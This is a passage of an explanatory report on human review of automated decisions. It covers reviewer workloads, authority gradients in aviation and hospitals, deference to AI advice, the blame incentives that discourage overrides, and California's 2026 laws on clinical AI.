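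Some calls have to be long. Nurses said calls with an interpreter often took 30 minutes or more. One nurse stayed on the line for over an hour with a suicidal patient until the police arrived, knowing that the call would distort her average for weeks. Nurses also said they used to have about ten minutes between calls to finish their notes or collect themselves, but now usually had 30 seconds or less when lines were busy.

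A nurse who doubts the software's recommendation needs time to ask more questions. One nurse, a union representative, told The Markup that she had seen colleagues receive lower scores for going against the software. If so, they had to worry about disagreeing as well as about the length of the call.

Kaiser rejects this account. A spokesperson told The Markup that the company does not judge staff by their average handling time or enforce targets for call length, and that people review and oversee its quality tools. The nurses spoke as their union was preparing to negotiate a new contract, with AI likely to be an issue. The Markup could not establish whether the alleged pressure had harmed patients. A 2024 request for state records turned up no patient complaints about Kaiser's call times, though patients might never know what a hurried nurse had left out.

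Kaiser's denial and the nurses' account could both be partly true. A company may have no formal limit on call length while individual managers still ask about every long call. That informal limit may discourage a nurse from asking another question as much as a written one would.

### What to do with too few reviewers

If the lender in the staffing example cannot hire 17 more officers, it has to decide how its 12 should spend their 3,672 minutes.

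The lender could avoid penalizing officers for the time they spend on overrides, either by leaving that time out of their averages or by counting one override as five confirmations. Officers would still have no extra time, and sixty overrides would still take 1,800 minutes. Either method can also reward overriding rather than careful investigation. An officer who investigates for 20 minutes and finds that the model was right would get no credit, and might be tempted to override anyway. The lender could credit the investigation whatever its result, but managers would then have to judge whether long investigations were necessary.

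A cap of 42 files per officer per day would allow about 7.2 minutes for each. But 12 officers would finish only 504 applications a day and leave 696, so 3,480 people would be waiting after a five-day week. Waiting can do serious harm. GAO reports that 1.2 per cent of applicants who appealed a refusal of disability benefits between 2008 and 2019 died before they received a final decision. A simple cap also counts thin and thick files the same, so a limit on large files, like the one the judges' union negotiated, may work better.

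Alternatively, the officers could check a random sample thoroughly and let the other scores stand. They would have time for about 510 applications, which would contain about 25 of the day's 60 wrong scores, and the other 35 would take effect unchecked. Sampling therefore catches more mistakes only if officers who skim all 1,200 files would find fewer than 25. The EDPS points out that reviewers often examine a sample after the decisions have taken effect, and that errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed. It recommends samples that represent different groups, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

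The lender could also send its officers only the cases with the least certain scores. Suppose the 400 least certain scores include 40 of the 60 wrong ones. Reviewing them takes 360 × 6 + 40 × 30 = 3,360 minutes, which 12 officers can manage. One score in ten would now need an override, so officers would see shorter runs of correct scores, but they would also have fewer easy files to give them a rest.

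This approach catches a wrong score only if the model's confidence in it is low. Confidence might be high for the care worker, because people who really do earn €3,000 a year seldom repay such loans. Her file would then never reach an officer. The other 20 wrong scores in the example are of this kind, and the lender would not hear about them unless the applicants complained.

The 12 officers would have 312 minutes left each day, enough to check about 47 of the 800 confident scores at random. They would find only about one of the 20 mistakes a day. But over a month of 20 working days, they would check about 940 files and find about two dozen mistakes, which would give the lender a rough idea of how many confident mistakes it was letting through.

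## Why do people stay silent when they think an authority is wrong, and does this apply to algorithms?

A loan officer who has time to find a mistake may still let it stand, because objecting means contradicting someone or something that is supposed to know better. Researchers have studied the same problem among pilots and hospital staff for decades, and often explain it by the *authority gradient*, the difference in perceived rank or expertise that makes one party reluctant to challenge another. The gradient is steep between a new first officer and an airline's most senior captain, and almost flat between two captains of similar experience.

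### The collision at Tenerife

On 27 March 1977, a KLM Boeing 747 began its take-off in poor visibility at Tenerife while a Pan Am 747 was still taxiing on the same runway. The collision killed 583 people. According to the Ministerio de Fomento's *Final Report Collision between B747 KLM and B747 PAN AM* (1978), the KLM captain was the airline's chief flying instructor.

The captain's flight engineer asked him whether the Pan Am aircraft had already left the runway. He answered with an emphatic yes and continued the take-off. Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, in *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), counted this answer among the captain's four fundamental failings. The others were taking off without clearance, disobeying the tower's instruction to stand by, and not stopping when Pan Am reported that it was still on the runway.

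The engineer suspected the right thing but put it as a question, which the captain could settle with one word. The captain's standing probably made it harder to ask again, though none of the KLM crew survived to confirm this. The Spanish conclusions also note that the weather was getting worse and that, under Dutch rules on working hours, a delay could have forced the captain to interrupt the flight. They add that two radio messages had overlapped, which made both the tower's instruction and Pan Am's warning harder to hear.

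### Unchallenged errors in 37 accidents

*A review of flightcrew-involved, major accidents of U.S. air carriers* (1994), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the NTSB had already found that the crew's actions were a cause or a contributing factor. The crews had made 302 errors, and 70 of these were failures by one crew member to notice or challenge another's mistake. Such failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, or 84 per cent. In 53 of the 70 cases, the NTSB considered the unchallenged mistake a cause of the accident.

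First officers were responsible for 54 of the 70 failures. In more than 80 per cent of the accidents the captain was flying and the first officer was monitoring, compared with about half of ordinary flights. More than half of the first officers were in their first year in the job.

Captains' tactical decisions went unchallenged particularly often. They made up 22 per cent of the original errors but 40 per cent of the unchallenged ones, and most of the unchallenged decisions were failures to act. For example, a captain might continue an unstable approach when he should have broken it off and tried again (a go-around). The NTSB suggests that a first officer has trouble deciding when to object to a captain's failure to act, and may keep waiting in the hope that the captain will act. Questioning a decision can also look like questioning the captain's authority, while pointing out a forgotten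 switch is unlikely to cause an argument.

A scoring model's omissions may be hard to challenge because nothing signals when to object. If the model fails to flag a forged payslip, the officer sees no prompt on the screen.

The 84 per cent figure does not measure how often crews stay silent. The NTSB could not tell whether the crew members who failed to challenge an error had noticed it, so the 70 failures include inattention as well as silence. The study also left out flights on which somebody spoke up and prevented an accident.

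### What airlines changed

Airlines responded to accidents like these with *crew resource management*, or CRM, which trains crews to use all the people and information available to them. Crews practise questioning colleagues and accepting questions themselves. The US aviation regulator's 1993 guidance, which the NTSB describes, recommended three parts: an introductory course, regular simulator sessions in which crews watch videos of their own performance, and continuing reinforcement from instructors and managers. The regulator warned that attitudes tended to revert after the introductory course without reinforcement. The NTSB wanted the whole programme to be mandatory.

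GAO later reviewed 169 accidents involving major US airlines between 1983 and 1995. Pilots' performance had contributed to about 30 per cent of them, and in at least a third of those the pilots had not correctly used CRM principles. This suggests that the principles were relevant to many accidents, but it does not show how many the training prevented.

CRM courses often teach pilots to make a challenge firmer in steps. A pilot might start with a hint ("That's a lot of cloud"), then ask a question or make a suggestion, then say what has to happen, and finally give a command. The Tenerife engineer's question was near the mild end of this scale.

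Under the *two-challenge rule*, if the pilot who is flying does not respond to two challenges, the other pilot may take over. In hospitals, where a nurse cannot take over an operation from a surgeon, the rule lets staff go to someone more senior.

Suppose an aircraft is 500 feet above the ground and 20 knots too fast, and the airline requires a stable speed by that height. The first officer says, "Captain, we're twenty knots fast." The captain doesn't respond. The first officer then says, "Captain, we're unstable at 500 feet. Go around." The captain still doesn't respond, so the first officer says, "I have control, going around," and climbs away.

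The rule sets in advance how long the first officer should wait before taking over, and makes doing so less of a personal affront. But it works best when the captain is silent. The KLM captain did respond, confidently but wrongly, so a rule that covered only unanswered challenges would not have applied. A broader version can cover unsatisfactory answers too, but then the junior person has to judge whether the answer was good enough, which is hard for the same reasons as making the original challenge.

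### What happened in hospitals

Most research on speaking up in such teams comes from hospitals. *Investigating voice in action teams* reviewed 26 studies, of which 22 were in healthcare and only two in aviation. CRICO, a malpractice insurer, says that reviews of surgical claims often find that a co-worker had concerns but did not speak up.

Training has had mixed results. *Trade-offs between voice and silence* reports that teaching the two-challenge rule to anaesthesia residents, who are doctors in specialist training, made their challenges more frequent and more effective in simulated operations. But *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* describes a randomised experiment with 71 practising anaesthesiologists that found no such improvement. Before a simulated emergency, 35 of them attended a 50-minute workshop on speaking up, and the other 36 attended it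 afterwards. During the simulation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthesiologist each gave them a reason to object. The workshop did not significantly change how they responded to any of the three.

An experiment of that size could have missed a modest effect, and 50 minutes of training may be too short. A meta-analysis of 11 studies, summarised by the patient-safety site PSNet, found that assertiveness training did make nurses speak up more, although it did not improve their attitudes or confidence. It also found that adequate training time mattered, among other things. But Guraya, Ennab and colleagues (2026), in *‘If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up’*, cite several reviews and conclude that the gains from such programmes are "modest, uneven and difficult to sustain".

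Staff may also avoid the direct phrases they learn. In *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, an obstetrician deliberately made errors in 13 simulations with 39 participants. Those with little authority mainly used indirect challenges. In *Trade-offs between voice and silence*, cancer staff described using questions and gestures to alert a colleague, especially in front of patients, but said this did not always work.

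### Leaders who invite dissent

If training the junior person has limited effects, changing the senior person's behaviour might do more. *Psychological safety* is a shared belief that people can raise concerns or admit mistakes without being humiliated or punished.

*Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014) describes an experiment in which researchers taught 55 medical students to burn tissue before cutting it, then had them assist at a simulated operation. The surgeon told some students, "Your opinion is important," and others, "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." He later instructed all of them to cut without burning. Of the students he had encouraged, 82 per cent questioned the instruction and did not cut, compared with 30 per cent of those he had discouraged. The experiment had no group with a neutral surgeon, so the difference may come from the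 encouragement, the discouragement or both.

In *Power and conflict*, Friedman, Hayter and Everett (2015) had residents work with a senior anaesthesiologist who made wrong decisions during a simulated airway emergency. The anaesthesiologist followed either a hierarchical or an inclusive script, and the residents were about equally likely to challenge him under both.

Certainty may explain the different results. The students had just learned the rule that the surgeon broke, so they had little doubt that he was wrong. In an airway emergency, a resident may suspect a mistake without being sure. Uncertainty, respect for experience and fear of repercussions were among the obstacles that the anaesthesiologists in the workshop experiment mentioned most often. If this explanation is right, a friendly manager will do more to help a loan officer disagree when she has the payslips in front of her than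 when she only has a vague feeling about a score.

Managers can increase psychological safety, at least as employees report it. In *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022) ran a randomised trial in a global healthcare company and encouraged managers to hold regular one-to-one meetings. Meetings about employees' psychological needs increased psychological safety. Meetings about carrying out tasks did so only in teams where it was already moderate. The company data covered more than 4,300 employees, far more than took part in any of the hospital simulations, but employees who feel safer do not necessarily catch more errors.

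### Does an algorithm have authority?

In Gaube and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, labelling advice as an AI's rather than an experienced radiologist's made no significant difference to doctors' diagnoses. If people stayed silent only because they feared a superior, they should find it easier to disagree with software, which has no rank and cannot take offence or give them a bad appraisal. The comparison is fairly direct, but the radiologist was only a label, and nobody had to contradict a consultant face to face.

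*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) shows how the two kinds of influence may differ. The study gave 165 people moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. One group heard six actors on a video call all give the same answer, which most people would normally reject. A second group heard these answers from a supposed AI, and a third heard the AI add a sentence or two of reasons. A control group answered alone. Participants in the first three groups gave their own answer aloud and then entered it on an individual form.

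The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the actors did, while the AI that gave none influenced them much less. But among people who heard the actors, 56 per cent of spoken answers differed from those written on the form, compared with 2.6 per cent for the AI with reasons and 0.8 per cent for the AI without. One participant explained, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

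This suggests that an AI can change people's minds without making them afraid to disagree. If so, telling loan officers they can safely contradict the model won't do much to reduce its influence, and giving them ways to check its reasons should do more. However, the experiment compares AI with group pressure and does not test deference to a boss. The actors were the participants' peers, and the dilemmas had no consequences for anyone's job.

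Other research suggests that machines exert less social pressure than people. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) notes mixed evidence on whether machines exert any, and says the wish to fit in is generally weaker with machines but can grow when a robot looks or behaves more like a human. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) describes an experiment in which people protested more about a tedious task when a robot was in charge than when a human was. In another experiment, people working with a human and a robot were more influenced by whichever had been given authority. A machine may therefore gain some authority if an organisation puts it in charge.

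### Borrowed authority

An organisation can also lend a system authority by buying it. One family doctor interviewed for *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* said he would probably trust an AI tool highly and not double-check it: "I assume it's gone through the right clinical governance." A loan officer might assume that the risk department tested the model, and that rejecting its score means disagreeing with the risk department. This effect is plausible, but one doctor's remark does not show how often it happens or how many errors reviewers miss as a result.

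In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) asked 1,261 managers in finance and human resources to check documents that contained planted errors. Managers in the same field received the same documents, but the researchers attributed them to an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee. On average, the label had no significant effect on how many errors managers caught.

The label did matter in the 23 per cent of cases where the manager's own organisation already listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. These managers caught 16 per cent fewer errors when the work supposedly came from an AI employee than when it came from an AI tool. They also asked for additional review 44 per cent more often, and assigned less responsibility to themselves and more to the AI. The study randomised only the label, and companies with AI on their charts were larger and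 more enthusiastic about it, so the charts may not be what made these managers respond differently. The managers were also supervising the supposed AI employee, so the result concerns responsibility at least as much as deference to a superior.

It is less clear than one might expect whether a system's record of being right also makes people reluctant to contradict it. Vinas and colleagues expected physicians who considered the AI reliable to follow its false classification of patients more closely, but found no such relationship. The classification influenced most physicians whatever they thought of AI.

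Doctors do sometimes reject a machine's advice firmly. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors prescribed drugs for a mannequin in a simulated ward, before and after seeing advice from a supposed AI. They said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations, or 92 per cent counting those where they asked for a senior opinion. They would also have stopped 29 per cent of the safe ones. In some cases a researcher playing the bedside nurse then tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind, and succeeded only 5 per cent of the time.

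This is much better than the results of most experiments with planted errors, but the conditions were favourable. The unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors were under no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the system on patients in real time. The experiment also didn't test whether a consultant could have persuaded them where the nurse failed, because nobody who outranked the doctors argued for the AI's dose. Pressure from a superior would have been closer to what a loan officer faces when their manager trusts the model.

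### Someone has to answer

A scoring model will give the care worker the same score however firmly the officer objects, unless the officer changes its inputs or somebody changes the model. Graded wording and the two-challenge rule can persuade a captain to change course, but they have no effect on software, so the officer's objection needs to reach a person.

Wikipedia's experience with ClueBot, a program that has removed vandalism from the encyclopedia since 2010, shows how people can challenge an algorithm. Leeds School of Business' *The rise of the bot boss* (2026) describes a study of the public debates during the program's approval. Editors could not argue with the bot, but they could complain to the committee that decided what it was allowed to do, and the committee could raise problems with the developers. The developers refined its rules and limited its authority, and error rates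 fell over time. The study had no comparison group. Wikipedia's editors are also volunteers who argue in public and don't risk offending a boss, so employees at a bank, for example, may be less outspoken.

A lender could name one person in its risk department who must answer officers' objections within, say, two working days. If an officer objects to the low scores of applicants with two jobs and gets no answer, she sends the objection again. If she still gets no answer, it goes to the head of lending. Where an override needs a colleague's consent, the officer's decision could stand after two unanswered requests, much as the first officer takes the controls. These steps are adapted by analogy, and the hospital trials did not test anything like them.

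The lender should not rely on applicants to raise the objections instead. HKUST (2026), a university in Hong Kong, reports that people are more likely to accept a negative decision as fair, and less inclined to question or appeal it, when it comes from an AI rather than a manager.

A named recipient can also make officers less careful if they start forwarding doubtful files instead of checking them. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, the managers who asked for more reviews caught fewer errors. The lender could require each objection to say what seems wrong and what the officer has already checked. But this would discourage some junior staff from asking for help, which would be a loss. In the intensive care simulation, junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70 per cent of cases and senior doctors in 28 per cent, and this may have made up for some of the juniors' inexperience.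 Simple requests for advice should therefore go to a colleague, without a form.

Officers could also record their own judgement before they see the score, so that the lender can see how often they disagree at first and then give way. All the doctors in the intensive care simulation did this, so nobody can tell how much it helped. The clinicians in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* also recorded a diagnosis first, but they still accepted the AI's answer in most disagreements and were usually right to do so.

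Recording a judgement may be more useful against pressure from people than from algorithms, because participants who faced a human group often gave different answers aloud than in writing. If a manager and two officers meet to discuss a difficult application, the officers should write down their answers before the manager speaks.

A first judgement also takes time. If it adds one minute to each of the lender's 1,200 daily applications, the total rises from 8,640 to 9,840 minutes, and the lender needs 33 officers at work instead of 29. A lender that cannot afford the extra officers could limit first judgements to the small share of files on which it hides scores to check its officers' skills.

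Finally, managers can ask officers where they disagree with the model. Officers can easily stay silent when asked, "Does anyone have concerns about the model?" A manager could instead ask, "Which score this week did you trust least, and what did you find when you checked?" This assumes there was one and requires evidence. The trials of leaders' behaviour do not show which wording works better, and their results conflict on how much a leader's manner matters. But asking takes a few minutes a week, and officers will soon notice whether managers follow up on the scores they mention and how managers treat the people who mention them.

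## What happens to reviewers who override?

A loan officer who approves a loan against the model's score takes a personal risk. If the applicant defaults, the officer can be blamed for the decision, whereas a colleague who followed a bad score can blame the model. This risk can lead even confident, diligent reviewers to accept outputs they believe are wrong.

### When is an override worth the risk?

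A simple model shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a reviewer considers only the consequences for herself. Let *p* be her estimate of the probability that the system is wrong, *C* the harm to her from a mistaken override, *F* the harm to her from following a mistaken output, and *k* the effort of overriding.

If she overrides, she always spends k, and with probability 1 − p the system was right and she also pays C. If she follows the system, she pays F with probability p. Overriding is therefore better for her only if

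(1 − p) × C + k < p × F

which rearranges to

p > (C + k) / (C + F)

If C and F are both 5 and overriding takes no effort, the threshold is 5 ÷ 10, or 50 per cent, so she overrides whenever she thinks the system is more likely wrong than right. If C is 9, F is 1 and k is 1, the threshold is 10 ÷ 10, or 100 per cent, so she never overrides. Even when she is certain that the system is wrong, the blame she would take for following it is no greater than the effort of correcting it, since both are 1.

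An employer can create such lopsided penalties without meaning to. Suppose a lender gives officers 10 points of blame for approving someone who defaults and 10 for refusing someone who would have repaid. The lender discovers nine in ten mistakes of the first kind but only one in ten of the second, because people it refuses rarely get a chance to show they would have repaid. An officer considering whether to override a refusal then faces an expected 9 points of blame if she is wrong to override and 1 if she is wrong to leave it alone.

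| Costs to the reviewer | C | F | k | She overrides if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame, no effort | 5 | 5 | 0 | 50% |
| Equal blame, some effort | 5 | 5 | 1 | 60% |
| Blame mostly for overrides | 9 | 1 | 1 | 100% (never) |
| No blame for overrides, little for following | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% (never) |
| No blame for overrides, more for following | 0 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| No blame for overrides, no effort | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% (any doubt) |

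The fourth row, perhaps the least expected, shows that an employer that stops punishing mistaken overrides may see no change if overriding is still hard work and nobody minds when staff follow a wrong output. The last row has the opposite problem, since a reviewer who overrides at the slightest doubt will reverse many correct decisions.

An organisation should want reviewers to base their threshold for overriding on the harm to other people. If missing a stroke is nine times as harmful as ordering an unnecessary check, a doctor should override a "no stroke" result once the chance of a stroke exceeds 10 per cent. But if ordering an unnecessary check is nine times as bad for the doctor personally as missing a stroke, the doctor will wait until the chance exceeds 90 per cent, even if overriding takes no effort.

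Most nurses and loan officers care about patients and applicants, so the model overstates how much penalties influence them. It also assumes they can estimate p, which is hard without the time and information to examine the case.

### How employers set the costs

If reviewers must justify overrides in writing but not acceptances, overriding takes more effort. It can also expose them to more blame, because the file then contains a signed explanation that somebody can criticise later. If the employer also required reasons for a random share of acceptances, the difference in effort would be smaller.

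Requiring a supervisor's signature takes time but spreads the blame. With C at 9, F at 5 and k at 1, the threshold is 71 per cent. If the signature reduced C to 4 but the extra work raised k to 2, the threshold would fall to 67 per cent. A supervisor who treats every request as a nuisance would raise the threshold instead, as managers who discouraged changes did in Poland.

Some employers might also set a target for the override rate. Suppose a lender allows its officers to override at most 5 per cent of scores, and 5 per cent of scores are wrong. An officer with 41 files a day sees about 205 a week. By chance, more than 5 per cent of her scores will be wrong in nearly half of all weeks, and she will then have to let a known mistake stand or exceed the limit. A minimum override rate would push her to reverse correct scores in weeks when few scores are wrong.

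Reviewers can be penalised for disagreeing even if no rule mentions it. Sales targets can have this effect on loan officers, and performance scores reportedly had it on some Kaiser nurses. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser, has also struggled with technology that scores her empathy, because she has a hoarse voice. A nurse who already loses points for her voice has less room to lose more for an override.

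Sometimes staff cannot find out what consequences they would face for an override, or who could make one. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, opens with a nurse called Susan. She spends a week looking, without success, for someone who can override the AI system that scheduled her for a shift she had asked not to work. During the shift she corrects errors in AI-written summaries of patients' records.

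Susan is fictional, a composite of real nurses' experiences, so her story cannot show how common such experiences are. The report, which draws on focus groups with nurses, finds that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes an error. A nurse in that position has to guess C and F. If she has seen a colleague reprimanded for overriding a tool but never for following one, she will probably guess that following is safer.

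Wells and Park examine several tools, including Timpani, a scheduling system. Twenter (2026) reports in *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* that nurses at HCA, a US hospital company, have complained that Timpani ignores their shift preferences and have raised concerns about staffing at several locations. These complaints concern a lack of authority more than punishment, but they matter here because a nurse who cannot change her own schedule has little reason to believe that managers will welcome her changes to a patient's treatment.

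A hospital can also require staff to respond to a tool. Many US hospitals adopted a program from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that later evaluations found it substantially less accurate than advertised. Epic says that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes, and that it has released a second version. If hospital policy requires a response to every alert, a nurse who ignores a false one breaks a rule as well as disagreeing with the software, which raises C further.

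### How jurors judge a doctor who disagreed with AI

Doctors also have to consider lawsuits. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked 1,334 online participants to judge a fictional lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. In some versions an AI had missed it too, and in others the AI had flagged it and the radiologist had disagreed.

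In the brain-bleed case, 73 per cent of participants sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the bleed, 50 per cent when the AI had missed it, and 56 per cent when the radiologist had worked without AI. In the cancer case, the figures were 79, 64 and 65 per cent. Disagreeing with the AI therefore weakened the radiologist's defence, but agreeing with it gave no clear protection.

These figures can go into the threshold formula if we assume that patients are equally likely to sue in both situations and would win the same damages. With C at 73, F at 50 and effort at zero, the threshold is 59 per cent. The pressure to defer from jurors' reactions would then be moderate, and much weaker than in the case of the lender whose mistaken refusals almost never come to light.

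A radiologist could avoid the worst position by reporting everything the AI flags. But more patients without disease would then have further scans or biopsies, and the experiment did not test how jurors would judge those harms. Telling participants about the AI's error rates reduced support for the patient, most clearly in the brain-bleed case. A hospital's records of its system's false alarms may therefore help to defend a radiologist who reasonably dismissed an alarm.

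An earlier experiment suggests that jurors also consider whether the advice was conventional. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) told 2,000 US adults about a patient harmed by a drug dose. Doctors who followed AI advice to give standard care faced less blame than those who rejected it. Doctors who rejected advice to give unusual care saw no similar reduction in blame. So when an AI recommends the usual treatment, departing from it is riskier for the doctor, even if there are good reasons to treat the patient differently.

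Participants in both experiments read short descriptions and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate. Most malpractice claims also never reach a jury. But few doctors know the actual odds, and their fear of a lawsuit may affect C more than the odds do.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of those who built it. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver, whereas here the human protects the system. The EDPS cites the idea as a reason not to add a human merely to deflect accountability.

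One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States, after which much of the blame fell on the operators. A light on their control panel had led them to believe a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

The understaffed lender could treat its officers the same way. An officer who has 1 minute 40 seconds for the care worker's file accepts her score of 40 without opening her payslips. When the care worker complains, the lender replies that a trained officer reviewed her application, and reprimands the officer.

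Blaming people more for following wrong outputs raises F, which lowers the threshold for overriding. If F rises from 1 to 9 while C stays at 9 and k at 1, the threshold falls from 100 to 56 per cent. But an officer who has no time to look at the file knows only that about 5 per cent of scores are wrong, so her p is 5 per cent, far below either threshold. She accepts the score in both cases, and is simply blamed more when it turns out to be wrong.

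This does not excuse everyone who works with a system that fails. An officer who had the payslips and half an hour to check the income, but did not do so, deserves criticism.

### California vetoes one protection and signs another

In 2026 California's legislature passed AB 2575, a bill covering AI systems that support clinical decisions. It would have prohibited employers from retaliating against health-care workers solely because they overrode such a system, or solely because they relied on it. It would also have let workers complain to the state's Labor Commissioner.

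The bill also dealt with lawsuits against the companies that develop or deploy these systems. A defendant can sometimes escape liability by pointing to a *superseding cause*, a later event that breaks the legal link between its conduct and the harm. AB 2575 would have stopped companies from arguing that a health worker's failure to override was such a cause. The patient would still have had to prove the rest of the case against the company.

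An earlier version of the bill also protected workers who only asked to override, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *AB 2575* (2026). The Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 2575* (2026) describes a required notice telling staff that they may override when they judge it appropriate. Such a notice would have answered one of the questions that nurses in Susan's position have to guess at.

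Supporters of the bill argued that nurses are the last line of defence because they catch errors before these reach patients. National Nurses United said in *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* that the bill would let nurses override unsafe outputs without fear and stop companies from scapegoating them. Hospital companies, health plans and technology groups opposed the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026. In his veto message, he objected that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards that are beyond that office's expertise, according to Azra Bihorac's essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026). Bihorac notes that he did not discuss the provision on lawsuits in the message. National Nurses United said in a statement carried by Targeted News Service that the veto gave hospitals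 "a green light to discipline nurses" who override unsafe AI.

The governor's objection has some force. A retaliation case usually depends on the employer's motive, which a labour official can investigate without medical training. But a hospital would often reply that it disciplined the nurse because her override was dangerous, and somebody would then have to decide whether it was. A future bill could leave motive to the Labor Commissioner and send the clinical question to a panel of nurses or doctors.

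The bill would also have had less effect than its supporters hoped if employers could easily find another reason for discipline. "Solely" is a demanding test, since a hospital might say that it disciplined a nurse both for the override and for finishing her notes late, and she would have to show that the notes were a pretext. Because the bill protected reliance as well as overrides, it would also have lowered F along with C. If both fall from 5 to 2.5 while k stays at 1, the threshold rises from 60 to 70 per cent, because effort is now larger relative to F and C. Protecting reliance still makes sense for nurses who had no realistic way to spot the mistake.

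Newsom did sign AB 1979, which requires health facilities and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps from 1 January 2027 to ensure that licensed professionals keep their independent judgement when they use AI advice, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. A nurse punished for a careful override could argue that her hospital had failed to take such steps. But AB 1979 does not replace the specific ban on retaliation that was in AB 2575. Existing rules on professional duties and liability continue to apply.

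Another new law, SB 947 (the "No Robo Bosses Act"), may help in some cases. It prohibits employers from relying solely on automated systems for disciplinary decisions and dismissals (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). If software gives a nurse low marks for departing from its script, her employer cannot dismiss her based on those marks alone. But a manager who looks at the marks and agrees with them can still dismiss her, and that manager is also a reviewer who faces pressures.

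Unions can also negotiate protection. Many US union contracts allow discipline only for "just cause" and send disputes to an arbitrator. A nurse with such a contract can already argue that a reasonable override is not just cause for discipline, although an explicit clause on AI would make the argument easier. The clause could also give her a right to ask for an override, which the final version of AB 2575 did not clearly protect.

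### Careless and biased overrides

Unlimited protection would cover reviewers who override out of laziness, favouritism or prejudice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that shows why that matters. The experiment tested 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany.

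The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". These people added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for job performance. They also received a loan of 100 units that grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how many sums a chosen applicant had solved or how much that person had repaid.

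Some professionals decided without AI. Others saw grades from a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, or from a "fair" AI, which ignored both. The researchers told those with an AI which one they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade.

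Participants often overrode the AI. Even when its recommendations clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, so neither the warning nor the visible use of gender made them noticeably more selective.

The AI still influenced the outcome. Professionals who decided alone favoured women over men. This bias disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the generic AI, which also led to discrimination against Italians. Human review therefore did not remove the generic AI's discrimination. Participants' own stated preferences for certain kinds of applicant affected their choices about equally with either AI or with none, so the fair AI did not stop reviewers from discriminating based on those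 preferences.

No manager punished participants in this experiment for overriding the AI, and overriding took almost no effort. They had far more freedom than a typical loan officer and often used it badly. However, their task was to predict who would add up numbers quickly, which is unlike hiring for a real job, so their professional knowledge was of little use. The AI had also learned from the same pool of applicants that it graded, which probably made following it more worthwhile than it would be in practice.

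Gaudeul and colleagues then interviewed 13 of the professionals and held workshops with them. The participants saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When their employer's interests conflicted with their view of fairness, they put their employer first. They also asked for better guidance on when to override and said they got too little feedback to know whether their decisions were right.

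The interview answers suggest that reviewers do not always need a threat of punishment to follow their employer's guidelines. However, thirteen volunteers cannot represent two professions, and what people say in an interview may differ from what they do at work. If a bank's guidelines favour applicants from one region, a loan officer may enforce that preference out of loyalty. A ban on retaliation would not change her mind, so the bank would have to change the guidelines.

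### Judging the reasoning instead of the outcome

An employer therefore needs a way to criticise bad overrides without deterring good ones. Punishing overrides that turn out badly deters both. Suppose an officer approves ten applicants whom the model scored below the cutoff of 80, and she is right that each has an 85 per cent chance of repaying. There is still an 80 per cent chance that at least one of them will default. If a single default leads to a reprimand, she will probably be reprimanded even though all ten decisions were correct.

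The lender could instead ask whether an override was reasonable given what the officer knew at the time. A colleague would review the file as it stood that day, along with the officer's reasons, without knowing whether the applicant repaid. Hiding the result matters because people judge a decision more harshly once they know it ended badly. The colleague should review some cases where the officer accepted the automated decision the same way.

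If each check takes 10 minutes, checking all 60 daily overrides in the staffing example would occupy two officers. Checking a daily sample of 12 overrides and 12 acceptances would take four hours, less than one officer's day. Sampling would miss most careless decisions on any one day but would identify a persistently careless officer within weeks.

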